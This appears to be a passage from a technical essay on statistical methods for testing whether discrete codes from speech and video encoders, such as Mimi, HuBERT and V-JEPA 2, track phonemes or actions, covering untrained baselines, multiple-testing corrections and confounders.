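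The quantiser also learns a good deal. Its projection from 1,024 to 256 numbers has 262,144 weights, and the only loss Liu describes for them penalises the distance between a projected vector and its codebook vector. This penalty fell from 0.0086 to below 0.0001 within the first 200 of 3,000 training steps, so the projection learned to place vectors very close to codebook vectors. The loss has no term for preserving other differences between clips. The quantiser's training affects which of the encoder's differences reach the symbols, although the quantiser cannot create a dependence on the action. Training it several times from different starting points would show how much the symbols depend on its training.

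### The data-processing inequality

The valid part of the argument is an instance of the data-processing inequality. Let X be everything the encoder receives, Z its output and S the symbol. Then

I(S; L) ≤ I(Z; L) ≤ I(X; L)

The proof splits the information that Z and S together carry about L in two ways:

1. I(Z, S; L) = I(Z; L) + I(S; L | Z). The last term is the information S adds once Z is known. It is zero, because S is computed from Z.
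2. I(Z, S; L) = I(S; L) + I(Z; L | S). The last term cannot be negative.
3. Therefore I(Z; L) is at least I(S; L). The same steps with X and Z in place of Z and S give the other half of the inequality.

X has to include the whole input because HuBERT's vector for one 20-millisecond frame also depends on the surrounding speech. The frame's symbol can therefore carry more information about the phone than the sound in that frame does.

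The inequality complicates claims about learning because training cannot give an encoder more information about the condition than the input contains. An untrained encoder that loses no information, such as one whose random layers happen to be reversible, already reaches this maximum, so training can only preserve or reduce that amount.

Training can still increase the information in the symbols, because a small codebook keeps only part of what the vectors contain. Suppose each clip is either bright or dark and shows one of two grips, with all four combinations equally common. An untrained encoder preserves both properties, but brightness changes its vectors much more than grip does. A two-entry codebook will then separate bright clips from dark ones, and the symbol will carry no information about grip. If training makes grip the larger difference, the codebook will separate the grips instead,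 and the symbol will carry one bit about grip, even though the vectors already carried that bit before training.

A similar effect appears in real speech. Yeh and Tang (2024), in *Estimating the Completeness of Discrete Speech Units*, trained classifiers to recognise phones. The error rate was 37.3% with a spectrogram, which records the energy in each frequency band over time, and 23.3% with k-means symbols for HuBERT's ninth layer, which take only 10 bits per frame. Some of the improvement may come from the surrounding speech that HuBERT uses, but the symbols cannot contain information that was missing from the recording.

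### What untrained encoders preserve

A layer with random weights usually keeps similar inputs close together and different inputs apart. If archery clips are bright and bowling clips are dark, their vectors will probably differ even in an untrained network. Engineers have long used this property in reservoir computing, where they pass a signal through a fixed random network and train only the final step that reads its output.

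In *Analyzing analytical methods*, Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) compared trained and randomly initialised versions of three speech networks. For one network, a classifier that predicted the phoneme from activity at a single moment did only slightly better with the trained version. Measures that pooled activity over a whole utterance showed a clear difference between trained and untrained versions. None of the earlier phoneme studies they reviewed had reported results for untrained networks. Higy and colleagues later included untrained networks as a baseline for learned codes.

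The result can also depend on the network's size. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. In the largest model, the explanation scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the smaller randomised models scored relatively poorly. Another measure showed that versions with similar scores still differed in what their directions represented. In the trained models, directions in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, while in the randomised ones they remained tied to one or a few.

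Heap and colleagues also found that randomising weights by redrawing them with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix gave results closer to the trained model's than using the weights from before training. Researchers studying symbols should therefore report how they produced their untrained encoders. They should also train a new quantiser for each one, with the same codebook size and data. Reusing the trained encoder's quantiser would put the untrained encoders at a disadvantage, because its cells would not fit their vectors.

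### The dead salmon and the random BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had not corrected for testing many places at once.

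The paper's own example uses BERT, a language model, with entirely random weights. It averages the model's vectors over each of 300 sentences from film reviews, then correlates the principal components of these averages, the directions in which they vary most, with whether the review is positive. Several components in several layers reach p < 0.05. Correcting for multiple tests would probably remove these correlations, but a simple classifier would still predict the sentiment of new sentences with some success. A random network still gives each word its own fixed vector, so the average reflects which words a sentence contains.

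The proposed remedy keeps the permutation formula but runs the complete analysis on randomised networks instead of shuffled labels. Twenty randomised networks are enough for a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048. The paper tries the test with 100 randomised networks on three tasks:

| Task | Network | What is random in the null model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 sentences | BERT | All weights | Every layer beats guessing, but none beats the null |
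| Parts of speech in 500 sentences | BERT | All weights | Only the middle layers beat the null |
| Coordinates of places from their names | Pythia-160m | All weights except the word vectors | The final layers beat the null |

In this experiment, beating random guessing on sentiment was not evidence of learning. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The trained network's advantage grew in later layers, and a larger sample or a different summary of each sentence might reveal a difference.

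In the place-name experiment, the null model keeps the trained word vectors and randomizes the later layers, so the comparison tests only what training those layers adds. The word vectors alone explain about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. Passing them through random layers lowers this to 38% by the last layer, and the trained layers do better than the random ones. If all the null model's weights had been random, the comparison would also have included the contribution of the trained word vectors.

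### When every concept passes a shuffling test

Shuffling can be too weak a test even for a claim of dependence if it destroys structure within the data. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) studied small networks trained to take a position and a time and return the solution to a physics equation at that point. They trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden vectors at 16,000 points of a 20,000-point grid and measured how closely the activity of each direction followed a concept, such as the steepness of the solution.

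When they shuffled a concept's values across the grid, every concept passed the test, with the real correlation more than five standard deviations above the shuffled average. Both the concepts and the networks' activity vary smoothly, so neighbouring points have similar values. Shuffling removes this smoothness from the concept and leaves noise, which correlates with almost nothing. Frames from one recording pose the same problem, since neighbouring frames are also similar.

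Patil and colleagues compared each network with five untrained networks and 15 trained on other equations. A concept counted only if the network's score exceeded the 95th percentile of the scores from those 20 networks. Of 25 concepts, 13 passed using the best single direction and 16 passed using a linear readout of the whole layer. If the tested networks had been no different from the comparison networks, only about one concept in 20 would have been expected to pass.

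A network can learn a task well and still fail to beat this null if the concept is so simple that any network represents it. The network for the heat equation learned the solution, a smooth bump, to within 0.1%, but a linear readout recovered the equation's concepts almost perfectly from every network, including the untrained ones. A network can also beat the null without learning its task. The network for fast convection failed to solve its equation, with an error of 98%, yet all four of its concepts beat the null for the best direction. Beating the null therefore shows that training changed the vectors, but it doesn't show that the network learned the task.

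Networks trained on other equations help separate the effect of this particular training from the effect of training in general. Liu suggests that marching and archery lie further apart because V-JEPA 2 learned to predict how scenes continue. Testing this would require a comparable encoder trained on something else, such as single frames, rather than an untrained encoder.

### Random codebooks

Comparing against a random codebook shows whether learning the codebook vectors made a difference. The simplest random codebook uses K random directions, but it can be too easy to beat. Liu warns that V-JEPA 2's vectors are all nearly the same distance from any randomly initialised entry and would collapse onto very few symbols. A fairer version uses K of the encoder's own vectors, chosen at random.

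Liu's codebook started this way, after a randomly initialised projection. At the start it used seven of its eight entries, with a perplexity of 6.59, equivalent to using 6.59 symbols equally often. After training it used five, with a perplexity of 4.64. Repeating the comparisons between actions with the initial quantiser would have shown whether training made the actions easier or harder to distinguish.

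In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared fully trained sparse autoencoders with partly random ones. For the partly random versions, they either fixed some parts at random values or kept the directions close to their random starting points, and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones, 0.69 compared with 0.72 for identifying concepts from a few directions, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for editing the language model's behaviour.

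The baselines still involved considerable learning. When the directions were fixed, the encoder could still learn when to use each one. When the directions had to stay near their starting points, the required cosine similarity was only 0.8, so training could determine up to 36% of a direction's squared length. The results therefore leave open whether a completely random dictionary would work as well as a learned one. But they do show that high scores are weak evidence that the learned directions are the right ones, and a second experiment by Korznikov and colleagues supports this. They generated vectors from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others, and three of four types of autoencoder found only 7% to 9% of the directions while reproducing about 71% of the variance.

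### Information the symbols leave out

The data-processing inequality limits what the symbols can contain, but it gives no minimum, so the encoder may represent a condition that the symbols do not track. Yeh and Tang measured how much remains by subtracting each vector's cluster centre and training classifiers on the remainder, called the residual. These are the error rates for HuBERT's ninth layer, with 1,024 clusters:

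| Classifier's input | Phone errors (%) | Pitch error (Hz) | Speaker verification errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 7.3 | 41.0 | 6.5 |
| Symbols | 23.4 | 72.9 | 21.5 |
| Residuals | 8.3 | 41.7 | 7.3 |

The residuals are almost as useful as the original vectors, even for recognising phones, which k-means symbols are supposed to capture. In speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person, guessing would be wrong half the time. The symbols therefore retain a good deal of information about the speaker, contrary to claims that quantisation removes it.

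A claim that the encoder lacks some information therefore needs a test on the vectors themselves.

### Testing many symbols and conditions

A table of 500 symbols and 40 phones has 20,000 cells. Testing each cell separately at the 5% level would produce about 1,000 false rejections if symbols and phones were independent. A single test of the whole table avoids this problem but does not identify which cells depart from independence.

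The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false rejection at or below 5%. For 20,000 tests, the threshold becomes 0.0000025. A permutation test needs at least 399,999 shuffles to produce a p-value that small.

False discovery control is less strict. It limits the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure works as follows:

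1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the k-th p-value a limit of kq/m, where q is the acceptable share of false discoveries, such as 5%.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is at or below its limit, and reject independence for that test and every test with a smaller p-value.

Suppose five symbols have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.039 and 0.30. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.01, so only one symbol passes. With q at 5%, the Benjamini–Hochberg limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so four pass. The procedure's guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. Tests on different symbols do not clearly meet either condition, because an input that receives one symbol cannot receive another. A version valid under any dependence divides q by 1 + ½ + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For 20,000 tests, this sum is about 10.5.

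The null distribution of the maximum handles dependence without such a penalty. In each shuffle, the researcher computes the statistic for every symbol or cell and records only the largest. A value from the unshuffled data is significant if it exceeds the 95th percentile of these maxima. When no symbol depends on the condition, the chance of any false rejection is at most 5%. A few hundred shuffles are enough, because every shuffle repeats the whole search. The statistics should be on a common scale, such as differences divided by their standard errors. Otherwise the most variable symbols will determine the threshold for the others.

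Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, used this method to search about 32,000 directions in a small language model. They compared 1,633 answers to introspective questions, selected because they contained philosophical vocabulary, with 1,994 answers to practical requests such as recipes. They shuffled the answers 200 times and each time recorded the largest difference in average activity across all directions. These maxima averaged 1.43, with 95% of them between 0.60 and 3.34. The largest real difference was 31.55, which gives a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005.

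However, the test shuffled individual answers, which came from only 20 prompts of each kind, with up to 100 answers per prompt. In the worst case, if all answers to the same prompt produced identical activity, chance differences would be about ten times (√100) larger. The maxima would then average about 14 and range up to about 33, so 31.55 would no longer be exceptional. Answers to the same prompt are presumably less correlated than that, but shuffling whole prompts would account for the correlation whatever its size.

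### Choosing on one half and testing on the other

A correction for multiple tests covers only the tests the researcher counts. A typical study also involves choices of layer, codebook size, condition and rule for assigning labels. If 500 independent symbols have no relation to a condition, their smallest p-value still averages 1/501, or about 0.002. A researcher who picks the best symbol and tests it on the same data will therefore usually report a strong result, even if no symbol tracks the condition.

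The remedy is to make all such choices on one half of the data and test the chosen symbol once on the other half. The halves should contain different speakers or clips. Patil and colleagues instead divided their grid points at random, so almost every test point had training points next to it. The null networks had the same advantage, so the comparison between networks is fair, but the scores may be higher than they would be on a new region.

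Splitting the data reduces the power of the test. In the invented four-symbol experiment, a test on half the inputs would detect the dependence about a third of the time, compared with 61% for the full sample. A researcher who can repeat the entire search on shuffled data may therefore prefer to use the null distribution of the maximum.

Choices made without using the labels do not need this protection. Liu tried three settings for training the quantiser and kept the only one that avoided collapse, a criterion that does not involve the actions. The switch from averaged to separate patches does need it, because the switch was made after a comparison between actions was nonsignificant.

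If the labels are used in the fitting, the null model has to repeat the fitting with shuffled labels. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave language models multiple-choice questions with a hint that named a wrong answer, and studied whether their later explanations drew on the hint. In one model, a direction fitted to the hidden vectors predicted which answer the hint had named. In all three runs, editing the vectors along this direction affected the explanation step more than editing them along a random direction with matching geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled hint labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The random direction was too weak a comparison because it had not gone through the fitting procedure. A codebook tuned using phone labels likewise needs a comparison that repeats the tuning with shuffled labels.

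Eftekharizadeh also divided the questions into three parts, one for developing the methods, one for choosing the remaining settings and one for a single final test. Patil and colleagues went further and recorded five predictions before training networks on three new equations. All five held, and 23 of the 24 individual comparisons behind them succeeded. For one equation, a linear readout explained 99% of the variance in the diffusion term, compared with 15% at the 95th percentile of the null networks. One prediction was that the size of the solution, which almost any network represents, would not exceed the null by the required margin.

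## Which condition the symbols track

Symbols that seem to track an action may track only a confounder, a property that varies with the action, such as the brightness of the clips.

### Dependence that disappears within groups

Suppose a codebook has two symbols, and a researcher collects 100 clips each of actions A and B. 80 of the A clips are bright and 20 are dark, while the counts are reversed for B. The encoder responds only to brightness, and assigns symbol 1 to three quarters of bright clips and one quarter of dark ones.

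| | Symbol 1 | Symbol 2 | Share with symbol 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright clips, action A | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Bright clips, action B | 15 | 5 | 75% |
| Dark clips, action A | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| Dark clips, action B | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| All clips, action A | 65 | 35 | 65% |
| All clips, action B | 35 | 65 | 35% |

Across all clips, χ² is 18, the p-value is about 0.00002 and the mutual information is 0.066 bits. Within the bright clips or the dark clips alone, χ² is exactly zero. Symbol and action are therefore dependent overall but independent within each stratum, which is a group of clips that share a value of the confounder, in this case brightness.

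Separating the strata can also reverse an association. In *Conditional Independence Testing for Discrete Distributions*, Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2023) reanalyse 4,526 applications to six departments of the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted a larger share of male than female applicants overall, but within individual departments the apparent bias favoured women.

Symbol S and condition L are conditionally independent given a third variable Z if

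p(s, l | z) = p(s | z) × p(l | z) for every s, l and z

Conditional mutual information measures the departure from this. It is the mutual information within each stratum, averaged in proportion to the size of the strata:

I(S; L | Z) = Σ p(z) I(S; L | Z = z) = H(L | Z) − H(L | S, Z)

In the example, the conditional mutual information is zero. It can also exceed the ordinary mutual information. Symbol 1 might, for instance, mark bright A clips and dark B clips, and symbol 2 the rest. If all four combinations of brightness and action are equally common, the symbol alone carries no information about the action, but it carries one bit once the brightness is known.

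Conditioning increases the upward bias of the plug-in estimate because each stratum has its own table. With d strata and large expected counts, the bias under conditional independence is about d(R − 1)(K − 1)/2n nats. For 100 symbols, 40 phones and 100,000 independent frames, dividing the frames among ten speakers raises the bias from 0.019 to about 0.19 nats. Without a correction, controlling for the speaker could therefore appear to strengthen the dependence.

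### Testing within strata

A permutation test can control for a confounder if the researcher shuffles labels only within strata:

1. Divide the inputs into strata by the suspected confounder.
2. Compute a statistic within each stratum and add up the results.
3. Shuffle the condition labels among the inputs of each stratum separately, and compute the sum again.
4. Repeat many times and compute the p-value as in any permutation test.

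In the example, every shuffle leaves 80 A labels among the bright clips and 20 among the dark ones. The shuffled data therefore keep the link between action and brightness, and the overall χ² of 18 is no longer unusual among the shuffled values.

The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test does something similar by formula, for two symbols and two conditions. In stratum z, let a_z be the number of A inputs with symbol 1, E_z its expected value and V_z its variance under independence, given the stratum's row and column totals. The statistic is

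(Σ (a_z − E_z))² / Σ V_z

and approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, however many strata there are. In the example, a_z equals E_z in both strata (60 and 5), so the statistic is zero. The test works well when the association has the same direction everywhere. If symbol 1 favours A in bright clips and B in dark clips, the differences can cancel. With a larger codebook, a researcher can test one symbol against all the others and correct for the number of tests.

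Both methods need inputs from more than one condition in the same stratum. If every archery clip is outdoors and every bowling clip is indoors, shuffling within strata changes nothing, and no reanalysis of those clips can separate the effect of the sport from that of the setting. The strata also have to be narrow, because two broad groups such as "bright" and "dark" leave differences in brightness within each group that may still explain the dependence.

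Controlling for too much can hide real tracking. Vowels are usually louder than consonants, so a codebook that distinguishes them may do so partly through loudness. Comparing only sounds of equal loudness would remove that part of the dependence. This control is appropriate for testing whether the symbols carry phonetic information beyond loudness, but not for testing whether they carry any.

### How many observations a conditional test needs

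Kim and colleagues study how the required sample grows with the number of strata. They measure the strength of conditional dependence by ε, the sum of absolute differences between the true joint distribution and the nearest conditionally independent one. For two symbols, two conditions and d strata, the best possible test needs a number of observations proportional to

max{ d^(1/2)/ε², min{ d^(7/8)/ε, d^(6/7)/ε^(8/7) } }

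With ε at 0.25, the term d^(7/8)/ε applies from about 40 strata to about 65,000. In that range, ten times as many strata require about 7.5 times as many observations. The requirement also rises with the number of symbols and conditions.

The usual chi-squared and G tests can have almost no power when there are many strata. Both tests sum the statistics from each stratum's table and compare the total with a chi-squared distribution with d(R − 1)(K − 1) degrees of freedom, where d includes strata with no observations. Kim and colleagues prove that, for two-by-two tables, the worst-case power of both tests approaches zero when the number of strata grows faster than the sample size.

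In a two-by-two table, χ² cannot exceed the number of observations, so with 1,000 observations, χ² summed across strata cannot exceed 1,000. With 10,000 strata, the 5% threshold is about 10,230, so the test could not reject conditional independence even if the symbol determined the condition in every stratum. The G-test fails too, because G cannot exceed about 1,390.

Shuffling within strata avoids the problem, because empty strata add nothing to the real or shuffled totals. Kim and colleagues combine this method with the USP statistic and weight each stratum by its size. The statistic needs at least four observations in a stratum. They also propose a version that gives rarer symbols and conditions more weight. On the Berkeley data, χ² and G with shuffled labels gave p-values of 0.005, the lowest possible with 199 shuffles, and the two new tests gave 0.04 and 0.03.

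No test was best in all eight of their simulated scenarios, which had 20 symbols, 20 conditions and ten strata. When only one stratum contained dependence, and that stratum used just two symbols and two conditions, χ² and G had low power and the unweighted test did well. χ² and G outperformed the unweighted test when the dependence was in the other nine strata. The choice of statistic should therefore depend on whether the researcher suspects that the codebook tracks a condition in only a few contexts.

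### Message length and linguistic style

Research on conversation provides a precedent for a confounded mutual information measure. Earlier studies had reported that people unconsciously copy each other's style, so that a remark containing an article, for example, is more likely to get a reply containing one. In *Understanding Confounding Effects in Linguistic Coordination*, Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014) reanalysed 51,498 utterances from the US Supreme Court and more than 30,000 from discussions between Wikipedia editors. They recorded whether each one contained any of eight kinds of word, such as articles, prepositions and personal pronouns.

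Longer remarks tend to get longer replies, and a longer utterance is more likely to contain almost any kind of word. Length alone therefore produces mutual information between the words in a remark and those in its reply. When Gao and colleagues conditioned on the length of the reply, the scores for lawyers responding to judges fell by a factor of 6.7 for impersonal pronouns, 5.3 for auxiliary verbs and 4.8 for articles. For judges responding to lawyers, five of the eight scores fell to practically zero.

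To avoid unequal bias, they computed the "unconditional" scores with the conditional estimator too, after randomly permuting the lengths. Both scores then had similar bias, so a change of estimator could not explain the drop.

Some dependence remained after conditioning on length, which could have come from the topic or tone of a whole conversation. Gao and colleagues therefore shuffled the replies within each conversation, which preserves its general style but breaks the link between a remark and its reply. In the Supreme Court data, the remaining dependence disappeared after shuffling, so they attributed it to turn-by-turn responses. The Wikipedia result was inconclusive. They caution that the test assumes each conversation's context is stable. If both speakers gradually become more formal, shuffling also destroys that shared trend, and a researcher may mistake the trend for a response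 to individual remarks.

### Changing one property at a time

A researcher who can choose the inputs may be able to remove the correlation instead of adjusting for it afterwards. *Probing neural audio codecs for distinctions among English nuclear tunes* (Vigneaux and Cole, 2026) studies whether Mimi's codes carry the pitch pattern at the end of a sentence, which can distinguish a question from a statement. The study used 48 recordings, made by using software to impose each of eight pitch patterns on three sentences from two speakers. Every sentence occurs with every pattern, so knowing the words does not help identify the pattern.

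The other 4,608 recordings came from 30 people imitating these patterns in new sentences. Imitation makes the speech more natural but weakens the control, because people may also change their timing or loudness. Linear classifiers identified the pattern with at most 0.31 accuracy, compared with about 0.13 for guessing. They separated the highest rising pattern from the lowest falling one about 90% of the time. In every task, Mimi's second codebook gave better results than its first.

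Matched pairs are an alternative to synthetic inputs. *Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives* (Shi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared words that sound alike but differ in meaning, such as "accept" and "except", with words that have similar meanings but sound different, such as "big" and "large". In Mimi and three other codecs, similar-sounding words had closer representations than synonyms. This result suggests that Mimi's first codebook, which many papers call "semantic", represents sound much more than word meaning.

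Martin, Gauthier and colleagues (2023) recognised in *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information* that controlled inputs can introduce a new confounder. They wanted to separate phonemes, the categories that distinguish words, from phones, the sounds people produce. In English, the "p" in "peak" comes with a puff of air. The "p" in "speak" does not, so it sounds much like the "b" in "beak". A code that tracks phonemes should therefore group "speak" with "peak", while one that tracks phones should group it with "beak".

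But a classifier could group "peak" with "speak" by detecting the preceding "s" rather than identifying the "p". Martin and colleagues therefore added a third class of sounds that also follow "s" and precede a vowel, and required the classifier to distinguish all three classes. Classifiers using HuBERT's vectors performed almost perfectly on both the phoneme and the phone groupings. A random network did worse, but still better than chance. All the recordings came from one speaker, so the result may depend partly on that person's pronunciation.

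### The Mimi study

The study of Mimi's tokens shows that a high score can leave it unclear which condition the tokens track. Saloev and colleagues asked whether the codec's first codebook works like an inventory of phonemes. They used two sentences from TIMIT, a collection of recordings of 630 Americans reading aloud: "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year" (the suit sentence) and "Don't ask me to carry an oily rag like that" (the rag sentence).

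To compare the same positions across speakers, they kept only recordings of the most common length. This left 58 speakers with 42 tokens each for the suit sentence, and 55 speakers with 35 tokens each for the rag sentence. The complete analysis therefore uses at most 2,436 tokens from the suit sentence and 1,925 from the rag sentence, with a codebook of 2,048 entries.

At a given position, different speakers often received different tokens. The average entropy was 3.79 bits for the suit sentence and 4.30 bits for the rag sentence, equivalent to about 14 and 20 equally common tokens. With 58 speakers, at most 58 different tokens can appear at one position, so the entropy could not have exceeded 5.9 bits. Saloev and colleagues compare the values with the 11-bit maximum for 2,048 tokens and conclude that speakers' tokens are structured, but this comparison makes the speakers appear to agree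 more than they do.

Within a sentence, the token predicts the phoneme well. Phone-normalised mutual information (PNMI) is 0.84 for both sentences. The shuffled averages are 0.22 for the suit sentence and 0.29 for the rag sentence, so chance explains only a small part of the score.

Saloev and colleagues compare the 0.84 with published scores of 0.71 for another codec, SpeechTokenizer, and 0.43 for HuBERT clusters. They call this comparison only indicative because the datasets differ in size, but the difference in content may matter more. The published scores come from the full TIMIT training set, where each phoneme occurs in many words, whereas the suit sentence contains only one "g", in "greasy".

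### The same phoneme in another sentence

For each phoneme that occurred in both sentences, Saloev and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare its token distributions between the two sentences. They then pooled the phoneme's tokens and randomly split them 1,000 times into groups of the original sizes. This shuffles tokens within strata, with the phoneme as the stratum and the sentence as the condition. It tests whether token and sentence are independent given the phoneme.

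The symbols are far from independent of the input condition. The divergence averaged 0.61 nats over 15 phonemes, compared with 0.14 after shuffling and a possible maximum of 0.693. The difference was significant for 14 of the 15 phonemes after correction for multiple tests.

| Phoneme | Observed divergence | Shuffled mean | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| /g/ | 0.693 | 0.166 | 0.001 |
| /s/ | 0.693 | 0.108 | 0.001 |
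| /r/ | 0.689 | 0.057 | 0.001 |
| /k/ | 0.668 | 0.114 | 0.001 |
| /t/ | 0.626 | 0.191 | 0.001 |
| Unstressed "oh" | 0.284 | 0.214 | 0.179 |
| /z/ | 0.187 | 0.101 | 0.034 |

For /g/ and /s/, the two sentences share essentially no tokens. The two phonemes with the lowest divergences are puzzling, because in standard pronunciation neither occurs in both sentences. The software that aligned the phonemes with the audio may have mislabelled some sounds.

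PNMI and divergence can both be high. Suppose a codebook assigned a separate symbol to every position in every sentence. Speakers reach roughly the same phoneme at the same position, so within one sentence the symbol would identify the phoneme almost perfectly, which would bring PNMI close to 1. But the "k" of "dark" would have a different symbol from the "k" of "ask", "carry" or "like". The divergence for /k/ would be at its maximum, although the codebook had no general category for /k/.

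Combining the sentences into one table would not reveal this. PNMI would remain high because tokens that occur in only one sentence can still each belong to a single phoneme. A better test would map each token to its most frequent phoneme in one sentence, then use that mapping to label the tokens in the other. For /g/ and /s/, the labeling would fail almost completely because the tokens in the second sentence would be new.

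The results therefore rule out a simple phoneme inventory, at least for most of the phonemes tested, but they don't show which property of the context changes the token. Every /g/ in the suit sentence comes from "greasy" and every /g/ in the rag sentence comes from "rag", so the test compares two words, however many people say them. The words differ in their neighbouring sounds, their position in the sentence and how the 80-millisecond windows fall across them.

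### How context could affect the tokens

The simplest explanation is that the windows contain more than one phoneme. A window labelled /g/ in "greasy" may include part of the "r", while one in "rag" may include part of the vowel. Every recording of a sentence has the same number of windows, so the boundaries probably fall in similar places for different speakers. This would make the tokens consistent across recordings of the same sentence but not between sentences.

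Mimi's encoder also uses earlier speech. According to *Moshi* (2024), the paper that introduced the codec, a transformer just before the quantiser can use the preceding 250 frames (20 seconds). The suit sentence lasts about 3.4 seconds, so any of its tokens could depend on everything said up to that point.

Training encourages some dependence on context because it pushes the output of the first codebook towards vectors from WavLM, a speech model that processes a whole recording at once. Each target averages eight WavLM vectors spaced 20 milliseconds apart, so it covers about 160 milliseconds, or roughly two phonemes. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* that even one WavLM vector contains information about neighbouring sounds. They took the vector from the middle of a phone and tested whether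 its features followed simple arithmetic, such as [p] plus the difference between [d] and [t] giving approximately [b]. This worked for the current phone and, less reliably, for the phones immediately before and after it.

Tokens can also vary when listeners would hear no difference. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Inconsistency in Discrete Audio Tokens*, encoded 0.2-second slices of audio both separately and as part of the original recording. The audio was identical, but the tokens in the first three codebooks matched only 61% of the time for the codec EnCodec, 48% for DAC and 27% for SpeechTokenizer. The study did not include Mimi, but if Mimi behaves similarly, some of the difference between sentences may come from instability in the encoder rather than from pronunciation.

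### The later codebooks

Saloev and colleagues also report PNMI for Mimi's other seven codebooks, with values from 0.56 to 0.67, and conclude that phonological information is distributed throughout the codec. They give no shuffled baseline for these codebooks, and the first codebook's baseline cannot serve as one, because chance scores depend on how many tokens a codebook uses and how evenly it uses them.

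A direct calculation shows that the baseline could be high. If 2,436 tokens are independent of 25 equally common phonemes, PNMI averages about 0.51 when the tokens are spread evenly over 500 entries and about 0.80 when they are spread evenly over all 2,048. The published values fall between these averages, so they could arise without any phonetic information in the later codebooks. Shuffling the tokens of each codebook would show whether the published values exceed the baseline, and it requires only the existing data.

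The conclusion is plausible for other reasons. *Moshi* describes the first codebook as operating alone and the other seven as forming a separate hierarchy. The second codebook therefore encodes the encoder's full vector, including any phonetic information in it. Saloev and colleagues instead treat all eight codebooks as one hierarchy, in which each stage encodes what the earlier ones missed. Shi and colleagues compared Mimi's representations with the shape of speakers' vocal tracts in MRI recordings. The correlation increased as they added later codebooks, even when they left out the first.

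### Replacing the first codebook

The replacement experiment used eight other sentences, all from one TIMIT speaker. The word error rate was 0.194 for the original recordings, 0.493 after encoding and decoding with Mimi, and 0.701 when every token of the first codebook was also given the same value. Replacing a single token had no effect. TIMIT sentences average eight or nine words, so the increase of 0.208 from replacing all the tokens probably represents around 15 additional word errors. Saloev and colleagues give no confidence interval, and the effect's variation between people can't be estimated from one speaker.

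They take the increase as evidence that the first codebook carries linguistically relevant structure. The increase could also occur because the constant value produces combinations that were rare in the decoder's training. The decoder adds the first codebook's vector to the output of the other seven, so an unsuitable constant could distort the sound those seven would otherwise reproduce. Replacing another codebook in the same way, or exchanging first-codebook tokens between positions in the sentence, would help distinguish the effect of losing the first codebook's information from general damage to the sound.

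They attribute the lack of effect from replacing a single token to the other seven codebooks, which may compensate for it. But one token covers only 80 milliseconds, and a small change in sound may not change any transcribed word, so the word error rate is too coarse to show whether the decoder used that token.

### Testing the allophone interpretation

Saloev and colleagues conclude that the first codebook represents allophones, the variants of a phoneme used in different contexts. For example, the "t" in "tap" has a puff of air that the "t" in "stop" lacks, and many Americans pronounce the "t" in "butter" as a quick tap of the tongue. The study's phoneme labels do not distinguish these variants, so a codebook of allophones would appear to have several tokens for one phoneme.

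The evidence offered for allophones is weak. A phoneme has the equivalent of about six equally common tokens, far fewer than the 82 it would have if the codebook were divided evenly among 25 phonemes. But a phoneme that occurs once in a sentence supplies only about one token per speaker, so 58 speakers could hardly produce 82 different tokens.

The entropy of the tokens for a given phoneme also seems to depend on how many words contain it:

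| Phoneme | Words in the suit sentence | Entropy (bits) | Words in the rag sentence | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| /k/ | dark | 1.28 | ask, carry, like | 3.36 |
| /l/ | all | 1.70 | oily, like | 3.93 |
| /t/ | suit, water | 2.12 | don't, to, that | 3.60 |
| /r/ | your, dark, greasy, year | 2.99 | carry, rag | 3.00 |

If each word had its own tokens, going from one word to three would add log₂ 3, or 1.6 bits, which is most of the 2.1-bit increase for /k/. The number of words cannot explain the whole pattern, since /r/ has the same entropy in both sentences even though it occurs in twice as many words in the suit sentence. Still, most of the pattern would appear whether the tokens represented allophones or varied by word.

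The two interpretations lead to different predictions about new words. If the tokens represent allophones, the "t" of "tap" should share tokens with the "t" of "top", even in different sentences, and share few with the "t" of "stop". If the tokens depend on the particular word or the preceding speech, the "t" of "tap" and the "t" of "top" may share few tokens. Researchers could test this without collecting new speech, because TIMIT contains thousands of other recordings, hand-labeled for variants such as the tapped "t".

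*Leveraging Allophony in Self-Supervised Speech Models for Atypical Pronunciation Assessment* (Choi, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) provides a suitable measure. It groups the vectors of each phoneme into clusters, then divides the mutual information between cluster and phonetic surroundings by the entropy of the surroundings. By this measure, vectors from speech models such as WavLM capture allophones better than standard acoustic measurements do. A researcher studying Mimi could use its tokens in place of the clusters. To get a baseline, the researcher should shuffle the surroundings within each phoneme, keeping all the recordings of one word together.

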